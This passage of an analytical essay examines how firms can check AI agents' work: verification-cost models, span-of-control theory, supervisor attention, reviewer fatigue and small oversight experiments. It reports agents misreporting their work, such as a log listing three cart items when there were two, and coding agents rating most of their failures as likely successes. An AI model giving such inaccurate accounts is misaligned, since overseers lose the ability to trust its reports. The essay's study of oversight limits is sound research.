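where *i* is how hard the task is to automate, between 0 and 1, and *K* is the available computing power, including the knowledge that makes it useful. The cost to verify is

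*c*<sub>H</sub> = *w* × *t*<sub>fb</sub> / *S*

where *w* is the wage, *S* is the stock of human experience and *t*<sub>fb</sub> is the feedback latency, the time before it becomes clear whether the work was right. A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may take years to fail.

The previous model measures the burden of review by validation time, such as the hour a reviewer might need to read an investment proposal. Catalini and colleagues also count the years in which the reviewer remains responsible for the outcome. Hiring more reviewers does little to reduce that part of the burden.

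Firms use an agent when *c*<sub>A</sub> is below the wage. They can afford to verify its work when *c*<sub>H</sub> is below *B*, the most they will spend on checking a task. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. To see how the zones change, suppose people can afford to verify 60% of tasks, and that how hard a task is to automate is unrelated to how hard it is to verify.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | If agents can do 50% of tasks | If agents can do 80% |
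|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 30% | 48% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 20% | 32% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 30% | 12% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 20% | 8% |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone. In the example, it rises from 30% to 48%. Catalini and colleagues also define a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify, which rises from −10 to +20 percentage points. They acknowledge that the gap can mislead. It is negative in the first case, although a fifth of all tasks are already in the runaway risk zone.

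Firms still have a reason to use agents without checking their work, because they save money immediately and their own share of any losses may be smaller than the cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues call this unverified deployment privately rational. They expect checking to shift from full review to sampling and automated tests as the number of agents grows.

In the model, a firm with more agents has more to lose, so it spends more on checking. The model predicts that firms disregard losses they do not pay for, but not that growing use of agents makes them indifferent to errors. Firms spend less on checking when agents are better behaved, just as they did when there were fewer errors in the example with *L*.

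### How much rests on the link to human time

The central result in Catalini and colleagues is that the share of tasks agents can do approaches 100% as computing power grows, while the share people can verify stays limited by human experience. This follows because computing power appears in the formula for the cost to automate but not in the formula for the cost to verify, so it can lower only the cost to automate. The mathematics is correct, but the result restates the assumption that verification depends on human time and experience and that machines do not make it cheaper.

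Catalini and colleagues allow for exceptions. Better monitoring tools can make feedback faster, and practice in simulations can build experience. AI systems could also do the checking at almost no cost, but the model then adds a penalty, whose size is assumed, for mistakes that agent and checker share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), another theoretical paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, likewise assumes that checking effort grows with output. It names formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires) and automated testing as ways the assumption could fail. The cost to verify is thus likely to stay high for strategy, design or writing, but less likely to do so for code with good tests.

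Three of the broader conclusions need more than the central result.

In the table, the verifiable share rises from 30% to 48% as computing power grows, because some of the newly automated tasks are easy to verify. Catalini and colleagues' prediction that the share will fall depends on a decline in human experience, which they argue will happen because automation removes the junior jobs in which people gain it. If experience held steady, both verified and unverified work would grow in absolute terms.

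The effect of experience on the cost of verification depends on wages. In the core model the wage is fixed, so more experienced people verify more cheaply. In a later extension their wages rise faster than their efficiency, so more experience makes verification more expensive. The core model therefore supports the claim that losing experts raises the cost of verification. The extension implies that losing them lowers it, although it helps explain why a firm might not want to pay for experts.

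The core model also leaves out the volume of work. The verifiable share counts kinds of task, and whether a task qualifies depends on the cost of one check. If the insurance office went from 2,000 claims a day to 20,000, its verifiable share would stay the same, even if nobody had time to look at the additional claims. Catalini and colleagues argue at length, and plausibly, that human verifiers have limited "bandwidth", but the formula for the cost to verify contains no limit on hours. They discuss rationing experts' time in their extensions, which they say they have only sketched and will treat formally in a later version.

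Their paper is therefore more useful as a description of how a firm could end up leaving work unchecked than as proof that firms will. For a particular firm, the important unknowns are how long each check takes and how much of the loss from errors the firm would pay.

### Fewer layers and wider spans

A model that leaves out checking time can make wide spans of control look better than they are. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) assume that either a person or an AI agent could fill any position in a company, including a manager's. In their model, the company gives each task to whichever is cheaper after adding an allowance for risk. For AI, that allowance covers unreliable output, breaches of regulation and damage to reputation.

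One of their theorems is that the best hierarchy with AI has no more layers of management than the best one without, and may have fewer. A corollary is that if a company removes a layer and keeps the same capacity to do work, the average span must widen. For example, a company with 1,000 front-line workers, three layers of management and ten subordinates per manager has 111 managers. With two layers, the average manager needs about 32 subordinates, and the company has about 33 managers.

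The corollary follows from the theorem by arithmetic, so it depends on the theorem's two demanding conditions. First, skill and coordination must cost no more to scale up in AI than in people. Banerjee and Singh include monitoring and human oversight in AI's coordination costs, which they assume rise no faster with each added layer than human managers' do. Second, whenever AI makes senior coordination cheaper, the company must be able to remove a layer without raising its costs. This second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Banerjee and Singh present their theorems as conditional statements, not forecasts.

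This model assigns errors a price rather than checking time, so in it a manager with 32 subordinates needs no more hours for checking than a manager with ten. The theorem gives a reason a cost-cutting company might choose wide spans, but it doesn't show that anyone could supervise that many subordinates. Its spans also can't be compared with those of Xu and colleagues, who count only the human workers per expert, not the agents.

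### How far the premise about load holds

The second premise of the argument that firms will cut too far is that the oversight load falls more slowly than headcount. The worked example strongly supports this premise. People spend 0.30 units of time per problem on checking, redoing and answering questions before AI, 0.44 when AI does 40% of tasks and 0.48 when it does 80%. The load rises by 63% while total human time falls by 47%.

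The starting point slightly favors the premise, because the model assumes that human workers make no undetected mistakes and need no checking. The insurance office is a fairer comparison, since its staff spent 120 hours a day checking one another's work before it introduced agents. Under the model's rule, it would still need nearly three times as many hours of checking afterwards.

The premise depends heavily on how long a check takes. In the worked example, checking an output and redoing it where necessary takes on average 48% as long as doing the task by hand. If that figure fell to about 7%, with AI still doing 80% of tasks, the load would fall as fast as headcount, and below 7% it would fall faster. A firm could plausibly reach 7% when a check means looking for a missing signature or running a reliable set of tests. It is much less likely to reach it when the checker has to follow the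 medical reasoning behind a claim, because that takes much of the work of deciding the claim.

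## How much work one supervisor can watch

If the work of checking shrinks more slowly than the staff, each remaining person has more to watch. The third premise of the argument that firms will cut too many staff is that one person's attention does not grow with the workload. Economists have tried since the 1960s to explain why a manager can supervise only so many people. Their models show what a limit would depend on, but estimating it for AI agents takes arithmetic and experiments.

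### Why one boss can manage only so many people

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) traces the limit to communication. Instructions travel down a hierarchy and reports travel up, and everyone who passes them on alters them a little. Williamson drew on experiments in which each person copied the previous person's version of a picture. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts how an owl had become a recognisable cat after eighteen copies.

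Williamson defined control, *α*, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. The rest is control loss. Suppose a firm has *n* levels and everyone above the bottom supervises *s* people. In the simplest version, which Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, sets out, the firm's output is

(*αs*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

With ten subordinates per manager, four levels and *α* at 0.9, the firm's 1,000 production workers produce as much as 729 would under perfect control. The firm could remove a level by giving each manager about 32 subordinates. If *α* stayed at 0.9, output would rise to the equivalent of 810 workers, and the flatter firm would produce more than the original as long as *α* stayed above about 0.85.

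Williamson expected *α* to fall as spans widen, because a busier manager has less attention for each subordinate. An extended version of the model uses the formula *α* = exp(−*ks*²), where *k* sets how fast control declines. If *k* is chosen so that *α* is 0.9 at ten subordinates, *α* is 0.35 at 32 and output falls to 122. A gentler curve would favour the flat firm, so the case against wide spans depends on the curve Williamson assumed.

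Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, looked at shirking instead of garbled messages. In their model, a supervisor checks each worker at random with probability *p*. If the check shows that the worker put in only a fraction *a* of the week, the firm pays only that fraction of the wage *w*. Workers who escape a check get full pay. Each worker therefore chooses *a* to maximize

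*p* *u*(*wa*) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*w*) − *v*(*a*)

where *u* is the value of the pay to the worker and *v* is the burden of the effort. More frequent checks make people work more.

Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, used a harsher rule, under which anyone caught doing less than the required amount gets nothing. Doing the work then pays only if *pw* is at least *v*. If a supervisor with *s* subordinates checks each with probability 1/*s*, the firm has to pay

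*w* = *v* / *p* = *sv*

A supervisor with 20 subordinates checks each one half as often as a supervisor with 10 does, and the firm makes up for the less frequent checks by paying each subordinate twice as much.

Calvo and Wellisz concluded that shirking need not limit a firm's size, because the firm can keep adding layers of supervisors and motivate each layer the same way. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result and cite a mathematical refutation, while Mookherjee accepts it and describes more realistic variations in which it still holds. The result requires that workers not know when they will be checked. If they know, they work only while someone is watching, and the hours of supervision have to grow in step with the hours of work.

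Keren and Levhari (1979), in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, left out shirking and asked how quickly a hierarchy can decide. Their firm minimises

*C*(*T*) + *wM*

where *C*(*T*) is the cost of taking time *T* to decide, *M* is the number of managers and *w* is now a manager's wage. According to Tarng and Chen (1987), in *On the Optimum Structure of the Hierarchy in an Organisation*, the planning time at each level rises in a straight line with the span, and *T* is the sum over all levels.

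In the simplest case, where planning time is proportional to the span, a hierarchy over 1,000 workers needs about 19 units of time and 500 managers with spans of 3, 30 units and 111 managers with spans of 10, and 63 units and 33 managers with spans of 32. If only speed mattered, the best span would be *e*, about 2.7, at every level. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, report the same number as the lower limit on the best span in Qian's model. Keren and Levhari found that when wages also matter, spans should widen towards the bottom of the hierarchy, where most of the managers are. They noted that businesses fit this pattern, while armies, which care less about cost, have more uniform spans.

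### What changes when the subordinate is an agent

Randomly checking a person's work also improves the work that nobody checks, because the person knows they might be caught and have their pay docked. That threat doesn't deter an AI agent from making mistakes, so a check improves only the output it covers. This puts the firm close to Calvo and Wellisz's unfavourable case, in which supervision has to grow with the work. The comparison makes agents look slightly worse than they are, because they keep working when nobody is watching and usually get things right.

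Agents also have an advantage over human staff, because copies of one model share faults. A supervisor who finds that one clerk has misread a form learns little about the other 99 clerks, but if one copy of a model misreads it, the rest probably do too, and one correction to their shared instructions or software can fix them all. The firm can then search its past work for the same mistake.

Control loss also occurs wherever AI agents hand work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate follows without question. They think this range is wide for present AI systems, since a model complies with almost anything that its safety rules allow. A small misunderstanding at the top of a long chain of agents can therefore reach the bottom unchallenged. Work is also delayed when an agent has to wait for a person's answer.

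### What a day of checking finds

A supervisor with 480 minutes a day might be responsible for 200 outputs a day that each take six minutes to check. Checking them all would take 1,200 minutes, so the supervisor can check only 80, or 40%. If 2% of outputs are wrong, there are four errors a day. The supervisor would check 1.6 of these on average and, with a 70% chance of recognising each one, catch about 1.1.

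| Outputs a day | Share the supervisor sees | Errors | Errors the supervisor catches | Errors that go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 40% | 4 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 400 | 20% | 8 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 2,000 | 4% | 40 | 1.1 | 38.9 |

The supervisor catches the same number of errors in every row. Once the supervisor's day is full, that number depends on how many checks they make, the error rate and the share of errors they recognise, and it does not rise with further output.

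Supervisors can check more outputs by spending less time on each. With three-minute checks, the supervisor in this example would see 160 of the 200 outputs, and would catch more errors than before if they still found over 35% of the errors in the outputs they checked. Some firms therefore probably spend too long on each check. Checks can also be too short, because below a certain time a reviewer cannot follow the reasoning at all.

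One supervisor can watch for shared faults across a large volume of work. Suppose one fault spoils 1% of the outputs, always in the same way. A supervisor who checks 80 outputs a day and recognizes 70% of the spoiled outputs among them has a 43% chance of finding the fault on any one day and a 94% chance of finding it within a five-day week. Those chances are the same whether the agents produce 200 outputs a day or 2,000, because they depend on the number of checks and not on the share of work checked.

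The volume still affects how much harm a fault does before it is found. In a week, the fault spoils ten outputs at the lower volume and 100 at the higher one. Rare faults also take much longer to find. If the fault affects one output in a thousand, the chance of finding it within a week is 24%.

These figures assume that the supervisor has an independent 70% chance of catching each instance of a fault. A person who does not understand a fault will probably miss it every time. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues on silent defects in a coding agent's work, as few as 8% of participants repaired the defect on one task. At that rate, the chance of finding the 1% fault within a week drops from 94% to 27%. A second reviewer with different knowledge would then help more than further checks by the first.

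### How long a request waits

Requests from agents compete with checking for the same hours. The simplest model of a queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, has one person, requests that arrive at random and answers that vary in length. If the person can give *μ* answers an hour and is busy a share *ρ* of the time, the average wait before the person turns to a request is

*ρ* / (*μ*(1 − *ρ*))

A supervisor who can answer ten requests an hour keeps an agent waiting an average of six minutes at half load, 54 minutes at 90% load and almost two hours at 95%. Part of the wait arises because some answers take longer than others. Tarng and Chen added waiting time to Keren and Levhari's model but gave every job the same length, and their formula halves the waits, to three minutes at half load and 27 at 90%. Standard forms and templates could therefore shorten a queue by making answer times more uniform,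 even if the average stayed the same.

A large staff sharing one queue responds to requests sooner than a small staff that is equally busy, and a firm loses this advantage when it cuts staff. If ten people share a queue and each is busy 90% of the time, a request waits about four minutes, because somebody is usually about to become free. If the firm keeps one of the ten and the number of requests also falls by 90%, that person is as busy as before, but the average wait rises to 54 minutes. To get it back to four, the firm would have to keep the person's load at around 40%, which looks like idleness to anyone comparing workloads before and after the cut.

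The supervisor can use the spare time for monitoring. In the example with 200 outputs, a person who spends half the day answering requests can still check 40 outputs and catch about 0.6 errors a day. At 90% load, the same person has time for only eight checks a day and catches about one error every nine days.

Researchers who study one operator controlling several robots use a related calculation. They estimate "fan-out", the number of robots an operator can handle, from how long a robot can run unattended and how long each intervention takes. If an agent works for 54 minutes and then needs a person for six, one person could serve ten agents in strict rotation, but agents don't take turns. When both times vary at random, each agent waits an average of 12 minutes per request, and the ten agents together do the work of about eight. The calculation also assumes that the operator knows which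 machine needs help, and people supervising agents often don't.

Agents that share a model are also likely to get stuck at the same time, as Waymo's cars did when San Francisco's traffic lights went out. If 30 agents meet the same unfamiliar form at 9:00 and one supervisor takes six minutes to answer each of them, the last agent gets its answer at noon. If the firm can send the first answer to every agent, they all have it by 9:06.

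### Attention when errors are rare

We have assumed so far that the supervisor stays equally alert all day. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* explains why that is unlikely. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the argument, the more the system can do, the more its operators lose their skill and their awareness of what is going on. Operators can lose that awareness within a single shift, though their skill takes months or years to fade.

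According to psychologists, people become less vigilant when they watch for something that seldom happens. In the worked example, the supervisor checks 80 outputs a day and approves more than 78 of them. If the agents improved until only 0.2% of their outputs were wrong, the supervisor would see an error about once every six working days. Careful checking would almost never turn up a mistake, and the supervisor would get very little practice at recognising one.

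Suppose a supervisor recognizes 70% of the errors in the outputs they check during the first two hours, but only 40% after that. They would then catch about 0.8 errors a day instead of 1.1. A supervisor who doesn't notice the decline will still report having checked 80 outputs.

More reliable agents still let out fewer errors in this example. At an error rate of 0.2%, 200 outputs a day contain 0.4 errors, so even a supervisor who caught none would let out fewer than the 2.9 a day that go out at 2%. But the firm then relies on the quality of its agents and gets little from its supervisor. If a new product or a software update makes the agents worse, the supervisor may not be alert enough to notice.

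Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect someone who is alert and looking at the error. Mitchell and colleagues link it to anchoring, since people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop reading what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as relying on an agent's plan to predict what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

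Rest may restore a reviewer's vigilance but probably won't correct automation bias. The reviewer might overcome the bias by working out an answer before looking at the agent's, but that takes nearly as long as doing the task.

### Experiments with people who oversee agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. The interface showed the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and approve actions that the agent could not undo.

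In the first study, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time. Leaving out attempts that hit technical errors or ran out of time, person and agent together got the task wrong in:

- one of nine attempts to put a particular pizza in a shopping cart;
- five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site;
- ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium.

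Most participants therefore ended up with a wrong figure for the aquarium, although they could have done the sum themselves. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log recorded three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the log.

The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused the agent to fail, so these rates can't be applied to ordinary office work. They do show that people with every means of intervening may not do so, because they haven't noticed anything wrong. Participants also found the record of the agent's actions long and repetitive, and one said that after missing a point it was hard to go back. This is a serious drawback when supervising several agents, because the supervisor will nearly always be returning to a task partway through.

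Dissanayake and colleagues' study of silent defects was more controlled. It compared tasks in which the agent's code had a silent defect, had an obvious defect, or was correct. They varied the order of these three conditions and of the tasks so that neither practice nor an unusually hard task would distort the comparison.

Participants repaired 39% of silent defects, but repairing a defect takes more than recognising it, so this figure isn't a direct replacement for the 70% in the worked example. If checks did put right 39% of errors, the supervisor with 200 outputs would deal with 0.6 errors a day instead of 1.1. Two of the experiment's three conditions contained a defect, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer who sees one wrong output in fifty. I expect attention to be worse in ordinary work for that reason, but professional reviewers who know their own company's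 code should do better than participants facing an unfamiliar task.

### Whether more requests can make a firm less safe

A firm that worries about missed errors might tell its agents to ask permission more often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens if each request tires the reviewer. The simulation uses 125 actions a coding agent might propose, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. A guard program scores the risk of each action and either allows it or passes it to the reviewer.

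Turan assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the chance of stopping a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to pass on | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard passes on everything |
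|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety improves as the guard sends more actions to the reviewer, but only up to a point. Beyond that, it gets worse because harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive.

Turan presents this as a result about a plausible model, not about real people, and the fatigue function largely guarantees it. The result also depends on the order of the requests. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, extra requests at the end of the list would not weaken any earlier review, and sending every action to the reviewer would be safest in this model. Sorting by risk suits work that can wait until the end of the day, such as a batch of insurance claims, but it is little use when an agent needs permission immediately. The simulation gives firms a good reason to measure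 how their reviewers' accuracy changes with the number of requests, but they should not base their settings on its percentages.

### Getting more from the same attention

Good supervision doesn't depend on reading everything. Auditors review samples of the work, and a firm can do the same with its agents. It can also give reviewers better displays and send them only the doubtful cases.

The arithmetic of shared faults is a strong reason to use sampling. The sampling needs to be partly random, so that every kind of output has some chance of being checked, and someone needs the authority to stop or change all the agents when a fault appears. A firm can also plant known errors in the sample to measure the share that reviewers catch and to give them something to find. Eight planted errors a day would take up a tenth of the 80 checks in the worked example. That seems reasonable if it shows whether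 the other 72 are of any use, though keeping reviewers alert takes further resources.

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising a task an AI agent had finished. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that listed the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process, so showing the process clearly can make a wrong answer more convincing.

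The third study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (a difference of 0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (by 0.85). With 12 participants, all three figures are imprecise.

Faster checking at the same accuracy increases a supervisor's capacity. If a better display cut each check from 6 minutes to 4.5, the supervisor in the example could make about 107 checks a day and catch 1.5 errors instead of 1.1. But the rise in confidence is worrying, because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask a colleague or look again.

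Selective escalation, which sends the supervisor the outputs most likely to be wrong, could catch more errors. If the 80 outputs the supervisor checked contained four fifths of the errors, the number caught each day would double to 2.2. But it is hard to choose the right 80. An agent's own estimate of its success is a weak guide, since the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested rated most of their failures as likely successes.

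An agent's recent errors may help to predict its next one. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, using records of coding agents from five software projects and 950 runs of agents on tasks with conflicting goals. On both sets of data, a model that took past errors into account predicted new ones better than a model that did not. The improvement was modest on the coding records, where the test covered 78 sessions containing 52 errors. It was equivalent to raising the probability the model gave to each error that occurred by about a fifth. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and they tested their rule for when a person should take over only on artificial data. Still, it would be sensible to watch an agent more closely for a while after it makes a mistake.

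Contradictions in an agent's own records are another possible warning sign. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI annotator reviewed 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. The errors typically entered less than a fifth of the way through, so a short check near the start could prevent a lot of wasted work. However, the study covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful runs contain similar contradictions. If most of them do, checking for contradictions would give the supervisor constant false alarms.

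Selective escalation still needs some random sampling, because a supervisor who checks only flagged work can't find the errors the flags miss. A supervisor who reserved perhaps ten of the 80 checks for randomly chosen unflagged outputs would catch slightly fewer errors but could tell whether the selection still works.

### Where attention stretches and where it does not

The premise holds for errors that differ from one output to the next. A supervisor whose day is already full catches the same number of these errors however much the agents produce. Better displays and better selection can raise that number, up to double in the examples here, but a firm can multiply its agents' output by ten. The experiments suggest that supervisors catch fewer errors than the worked example assumes, although the experiments were small and used errors far more common than one in fifty. The premise also holds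 for requests for help, where a small team does worse than its share of the work would suggest.

The case for adding checks as volume grows is much weaker for shared faults, because a fixed number of checks finds them about as quickly at any volume. This holds only if the reviewer can recognise the faults and the firm can tolerate the damage they do before they are found.

At the insurance office, the 13 remaining staff could make 1,040 six-minute checks a day if they did nothing else. If they recognized 70% of the errors in the claims they checked, they would almost certainly find, on the first day, a single fault that spoils 1% of claims, whether the agents handled 2,000 claims a day or 20,000. If instead 2% of claims contained unrelated errors, the staff would catch about 15 errors a day, out of 40 at 2,000 claims or 400 at 20,000.

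## What studies of firms show about wider spans of control

Firms widened spans of control long before they had AI agents, so there is evidence on what happens when one person becomes responsible for more subordinates. Nearly all of it concerns people supervising people. It shows that spans widen for several reasons, some unrelated to how much supervision the work needs. Few studies record whether the work got worse, and the best of those that do come from hospitals.

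### Flatter hierarchies in large American firms

Rajan and Wulf (2006), in *The Flattening Firm*, examined job descriptions, reporting lines and pay in more than 300 large US firms from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. Over that time, the number of managers who reported directly to the chief executive rose, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell. More division heads also became officers of the firm, which suggests that they gained authority as their boss had less attention to give each of them. The data cover only the top of each hierarchy. A chief executive with more direct reports can leave them to work independently, but a supervisor of claims clerks still has to check the clerks' work.

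Some of this flattening was a response to competition. Guadalupe and Wulf, in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, used trade liberalisation as a natural experiment on large US firms between 1986 and 1999. Firms that faced more competition removed positions between the chief executive and division managers and gave the chief executive more direct reports. Competition doesn't make subordinates better at their jobs, so a wide span is poor evidence that they need little supervision.

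### What French firms did when they removed a layer

According to the theory of knowledge hierarchies, a firm that removes a layer of management loses people who used to answer hard questions, so the remaining staff should know more, ask fewer questions and work under wider spans of control.

Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, compared this with records of 72,000 to 78,000 French manufacturers a year from 2002 to 2007, which accounted for about 90% of the sector's value added. They sorted employees by occupation into up to four layers: clerks and manual workers, supervisors, senior staff, and paid owners and directors. They used pay to measure knowledge.

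The prediction about knowledge held. When firms dropped a layer, average pay in the remaining layers rose by about 12% relative to the general trend, and when firms added a layer, it fell by about as much. Firms did this mostly by changing who worked in each layer, and seldom by changing any one person's pay. Firms that dropped layers tended to end up with more experienced staff.

The prediction about spans mostly failed. The table shows average changes in the two lowest layers, calculated from the study's estimates.

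| Change in the firm | Workers' pay | Supervisors' pay | Hours of work per hour of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers to three | −5% | −23% | +19% |
| Three layers to four | −2% | −6% | +7% |
| Three layers to two | +6% | +28% | −15% |
| Four layers to three | +1% | +4% | −6% |

In firms that went from three layers to two, the remaining staff earned more, but each hour of supervision covered less work. A firm could produce both results just by relabelling some senior managers as supervisors. Caliendo and colleagues reject that explanation for the pay changes because the distribution of pay across the whole firm also shifted. They suggest several reasons why spans did not follow the theory, including that firms can expand their lower layers faster than their higher ones. Spans did follow the theory in firms that grew without adding a layer, where pay rose in every layer and hours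 grew fastest at the bottom.

The researchers stress that these results are correlations. The French firms that dropped a layer were also shrinking, with total hours down about 6% relative to trend, whereas a firm that brings in agents may maintain or raise its output. The ratio of hours between two occupations is also only a rough measure of how many people report to one boss. The finding about knowledge is sturdier. It suggests that a flatter firm needs people with more knowledge in the layers it keeps, and a firm that flattens to save money may be reluctant to pay for them.

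### Why software and networks move decisions in opposite directions

Technology affects spans of control differently depending on whether it helps people find things out for themselves or ask somebody else. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) draw this distinction in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. A nurse with good diagnostic tools can treat patients who would once have needed a doctor, so decisions move down the hierarchy. The telephone moves decisions up, because an ambassador who can call home makes fewer of them than one whose letters took weeks.

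If each worker meets one problem a day and each request for help takes a tenth of a solver's day, software that lets workers solve 95% of their problems instead of 90% raises the solver's span from 100 workers to 200. A messaging system that halves the time per request would also raise the span to 200 if nothing else changed. But when help takes less time, the firm has less reason to employ knowledgeable workers. If it hires people who solve only 80% of their problems, the solver's span falls back to 100, and the solver answers twice as many requests as at the start.

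Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers asked plant managers how many people reported to them directly and who made various decisions. The managers did not know the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about how well each firm was doing. The researchers then matched the answers to commercial data on the software each firm used.

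Plant managers had more say over investment, hiring and new products in firms with company-wide planning databases, and less in firms with internal networks. Workers with computer-aided design and manufacturing software had more control over their own tasks, and their plant managers had wider spans. The workers' greater control counts against the view that such software simply takes over routine tasks, which would have left them with fewer decisions. Internal networks had no clear effect on spans, which is consistent with the theory.

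However, a 60% increase in the use of design and manufacturing software went with a span only 0.4% wider, partly because few firms had the software to begin with. This is only a correlation, as Bloom and colleagues had no test of whether the software caused the wider spans. They could test for cause and effect with the planning databases, because firms closer to Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier has its headquarters, were more likely to adopt them for reasons unrelated to how the firms were run.

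### Robots, and AI before agents

Robots are a closer precedent for agents because they do the work themselves. *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020) used customs records to identify Canadian firms that had imported robots, and linked those firms to tax records and a workplace survey. Dixon, Hong and Wu (2021) later published the study as *The Robot Revolution*.

Firms that bought robots went on to employ more people but fewer managers. Between 2001 and 2006, the number of managers at these firms fell by about half, compared with a 5% fall at other firms. After allowing for lasting differences between workplaces, a doubling of the stock of robots was associated with about 5% fewer managers. Firms hired fewer managers, and more of the existing ones left. The managers who stayed had more people under them, but the survey's count includes indirect subordinates, so the increase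 does not necessarily mean more direct reports.

Dixon's explanation is that robots reduce the need for supervision. A robot repeats a movement precisely and doesn't get tired, so managers have fewer errors to look for. Robots also led firms to employ fewer middle-skilled workers and more low-skilled ones, whose standardised work is easier to monitor. Consistent with this, firms that invested in robots came to attach more importance to quality, but not to labour costs. Workers took over decisions about training, and owners and headquarters took over decisions about production technology, so the remaining managers did not gain the authority of those who had left.

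If Dixon is right, the need for supervision fell along with the number of supervisors, and work was checked no less thoroughly under the wider spans. This is only weak evidence that the same would happen with AI agents. Ide and Talamàs distinguish robots and business software, which automate work that people can write down as rules, from AI, which can also do work that people can't reduce to rules. A firm can measure whether a weld is in the right place, but someone may have to read a medical history to judge whether an agent has understood it.

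*Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023) used résumés and job advertisements to measure US firms' investment in AI during the 2010s, before AI agents existed. As firms invested more, junior employees made up a larger share of the workforce, and middle managers and senior staff smaller shares. That fits with wider spans of control, but seniority on a résumé doesn't show who reports to whom. Most AI of that period made predictions for people to use, and firms had to hire technical staff to build it. Some of the change may therefore reflect that hiring rather than a reduced need to supervise other employees.

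### The recent rise in direct reports

Spans have widened again in the past few years, at least in some firms. Harter's *Span of Control* reports Gallup surveys in which the average US manager's team had 12.1 people in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% larger than in 2013. The median has stayed at five or six, so most managers have not seen such a large increase. A minority of very large teams raises the average. While about two thirds of managers have fewer than ten direct reports, 13% have 25 or more.

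In the Fortune article *The megamanager era*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes the trend toward wider spans to AI and cites a Meta engineering division with 50 employees per manager. But the article does not compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Lichtenberg also reports that the average span has nearly doubled since 2013, about twice the increase that Gallup reports. Competitive pressure led firms to flatten their hierarchies in the 1990s, before AI agents were available, and ordinary cost-cutting could explain much of the recent rise too. To separate the effect of AI from that of cost-cutting, researchers would have to follow spans over several years in firms that adopted generative AI and in similar firms that didn't.

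Gallup's figures on how managers spend their time may be more useful. About 97% of managers have work of their own besides leading a team, and it takes up a median of 40% of their time. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 24 hours for the team. A manager with six subordinates could give each of them four hours, and one with 12 could give each two. One with 50 could give each less than half an hour, which is enough for a weekly conversation but hardly enough to check anyone's work.

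### Whether wide spans do harm

Gallup's evidence on harm concerns morale, and a team with high morale can still make mistakes. Harter reports that managers with a lot of work of their own become less engaged as their teams grow. Among employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week, about 70% were engaged, whatever the size of the team, compared with about 25% of the rest. However, people who already like their jobs may be quicker to call feedback meaningful, and Gallup sells tools for selecting and training managers.

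A proper test needs records of both how many jobs a supervisor was covering and how each job turned out. Anaesthesia in US hospitals comes close to meeting this requirement. An anaesthesiologist often covers several operations at once, while a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee stays with each patient. Anaesthesiologists sign in and out of each operation, so researchers can tell from the records how many they were covering at any moment.

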